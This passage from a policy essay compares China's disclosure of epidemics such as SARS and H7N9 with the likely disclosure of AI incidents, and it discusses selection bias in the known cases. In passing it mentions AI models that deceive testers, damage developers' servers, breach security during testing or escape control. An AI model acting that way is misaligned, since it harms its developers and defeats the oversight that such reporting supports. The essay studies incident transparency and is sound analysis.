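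Australia found out at least 29 days after OpenAI did, and WHO found out 33 days after a doctor in Shanghai first suspected H7N9. The comparison is rough, since an email about a security flaw is a much smaller matter than a new influenza, but it shows that a month's delay is not in itself a sign of an authoritarian state. A company with a reputation to protect and no legal duty to disclose can be just as slow. Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

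AI companies did not always answer official questions either. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to tell them. The European Commission had more leverage because it can fine developers under the EU's AI Act. It sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October and was still assessing their replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

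Australia and China differed more in how much became public afterwards. Within months of the Medicare break-in, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it at a senator's request. Outsiders still don't know for certain which day China's central government learned of SARS.

### What carries over to AI

Infected people travel, so officials who hide a growing outbreak can expect foreign doctors to find it eventually. An AI model that deceives its testers or damages its developer's own servers may never affect anything outside one data centre. Officials benefit from secrecy only if the chance of exposure is low enough. For a contained AI failure that chance could be close to zero, which makes secrecy much more attractive than in an epidemic.

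Silence about a contained failure also does less harm abroad, because nobody there needs protection from it, but it deprives other developers of a warning. Anthropic started looking for incidents because of what OpenAI had published, and found its three within two days. If a Chinese laboratory kept a similar discovery to itself, other developers would go on running the same tests with the same weakness.

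Incidents that reach other networks are harder to conceal. Hugging Face disclosed its breach three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, and independent researchers pieced together the wiki episode from public edits. If a Chinese company has published a model's weights, foreign laboratories can examine the model without asking Beijing, much as they could work with the virus's genome once it was public. Outsiders may still see an attack without knowing who caused it. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission. In a Chinese case, Beijing could use such an interval to come forward, or wait to see whether investigators traced the attack.

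Past epidemics are a better guide to which stage of disclosure will be slow than to how many days it will take, because AI incidents can move faster. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted about six days, as long as news from Wuhan took to reach the head of China's disease control centre. Even if Beijing matched its shortest notification delay of four days, the warning could arrive after most of the damage was done.

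Investigators can also answer some questions faster from computer records than from a virus laboratory. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in two days, whereas doctors in Shanghai needed weeks to identify H7N9. A company with good logs would therefore have less excuse for waiting until it was certain. But logs help only if someone checks them, whereas doctors can notice an epidemic without searching for it because sick people go to hospital. In two of the four American cases, the longest delay came before the developer had noticed anything.

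Fewer organisations also hold the evidence of an AI incident. By the time China released the COVID-19 genome, several Chinese institutions had it, and a Thai scientist had worked out part of it from a traveller's sample. Foreigners could not obtain an AI company's logs in that way. Even in the United States, OpenAI decided what outside investigators could see of the Hugging Face breach. It limited them to about a week of events and gave them a few days in its offices. A Chinese company would probably also need its regulator's approval to share its records. That could delay the data for a very long time, and the records from Wuhan's animal markets, which WHO was still requesting in 2025, may be a closer precedent than the genome.

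Fewer offices stand between a company and Beijing, however, so news of an AI incident could reach the central government sooner than news of an outbreak. That would still require managers to report the incident, and Alibaba Cloud was slow to report the Log4j vulnerability to the government.

Rivalry adds a reason for secrecy that was mostly absent in epidemics. An honest account of an AI incident might reveal industrial secrets, which publishing the SARS genome did not. Beijing could limit what it revealed by warning that a model had escaped control without explaining how the model worked. That would shorten the notification delay but leave foreign engineers without the data they needed.

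AI also has no equivalent of WHO. China answered WHO's questions promptly in 2023, and in 2020 WHO staff could at least keep asking. The IAEA played a similar part over Taishan. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor, but the monitor is more like a press archive. Its entry on the Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-generated summary dated a month after the company's announcement.

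Developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe, according to Nolan. A Chinese company that offered such a model in Europe should have the same duty, so the AI Office might hear of an incident before the US government did. The rules would probably not cover a model that the company used only in China, and the EU's AI Act exempts research.

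Epidemics are therefore a reasonable guide to AI incidents that cross a border and leave visible victims. They probably make disclosure look more likely than it is for failures that stay inside a Chinese company.

### Few cases, and only the known ones

Three outbreaks, one inquiry about childhood pneumonia and one reactor case are very little evidence. The speed of China's H7N9 disclosure has several plausible explanations, and a single case cannot show which mattered most. Differences in speed between outbreaks could also have several causes, because China had different leaders during SARS than during the two later outbreaks, and its reporting system changed between one outbreak and the next.

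The selection of cases is a more serious problem, because people can study only the incidents they know about. An outbreak that local officials hid until it died out is missing from the data, which makes China look more open than it was. Prompt, routine reports also attract little attention, and omitting them has the opposite effect. China kept reporting H7N9 cases to WHO for years, but the month before the first announcement has received most of the scrutiny.

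Suppose a country had ten dangerous incidents. It reported five within a week, and people forgot them. It hid three for good, and the other two came out late and became famous. Someone who studied only the famous two would wrongly conclude that the country always reported late. Nobody knows the real proportions for China.

The American cases have the same weakness. They are public because a victim spoke, employees talked to a reporter, or a company searched its records and published what it found. Other developers may have searched and said nothing, or never searched. The four cases therefore don't show that American agents escape more often than Chinese ones, or that American companies usually disclose their incidents.
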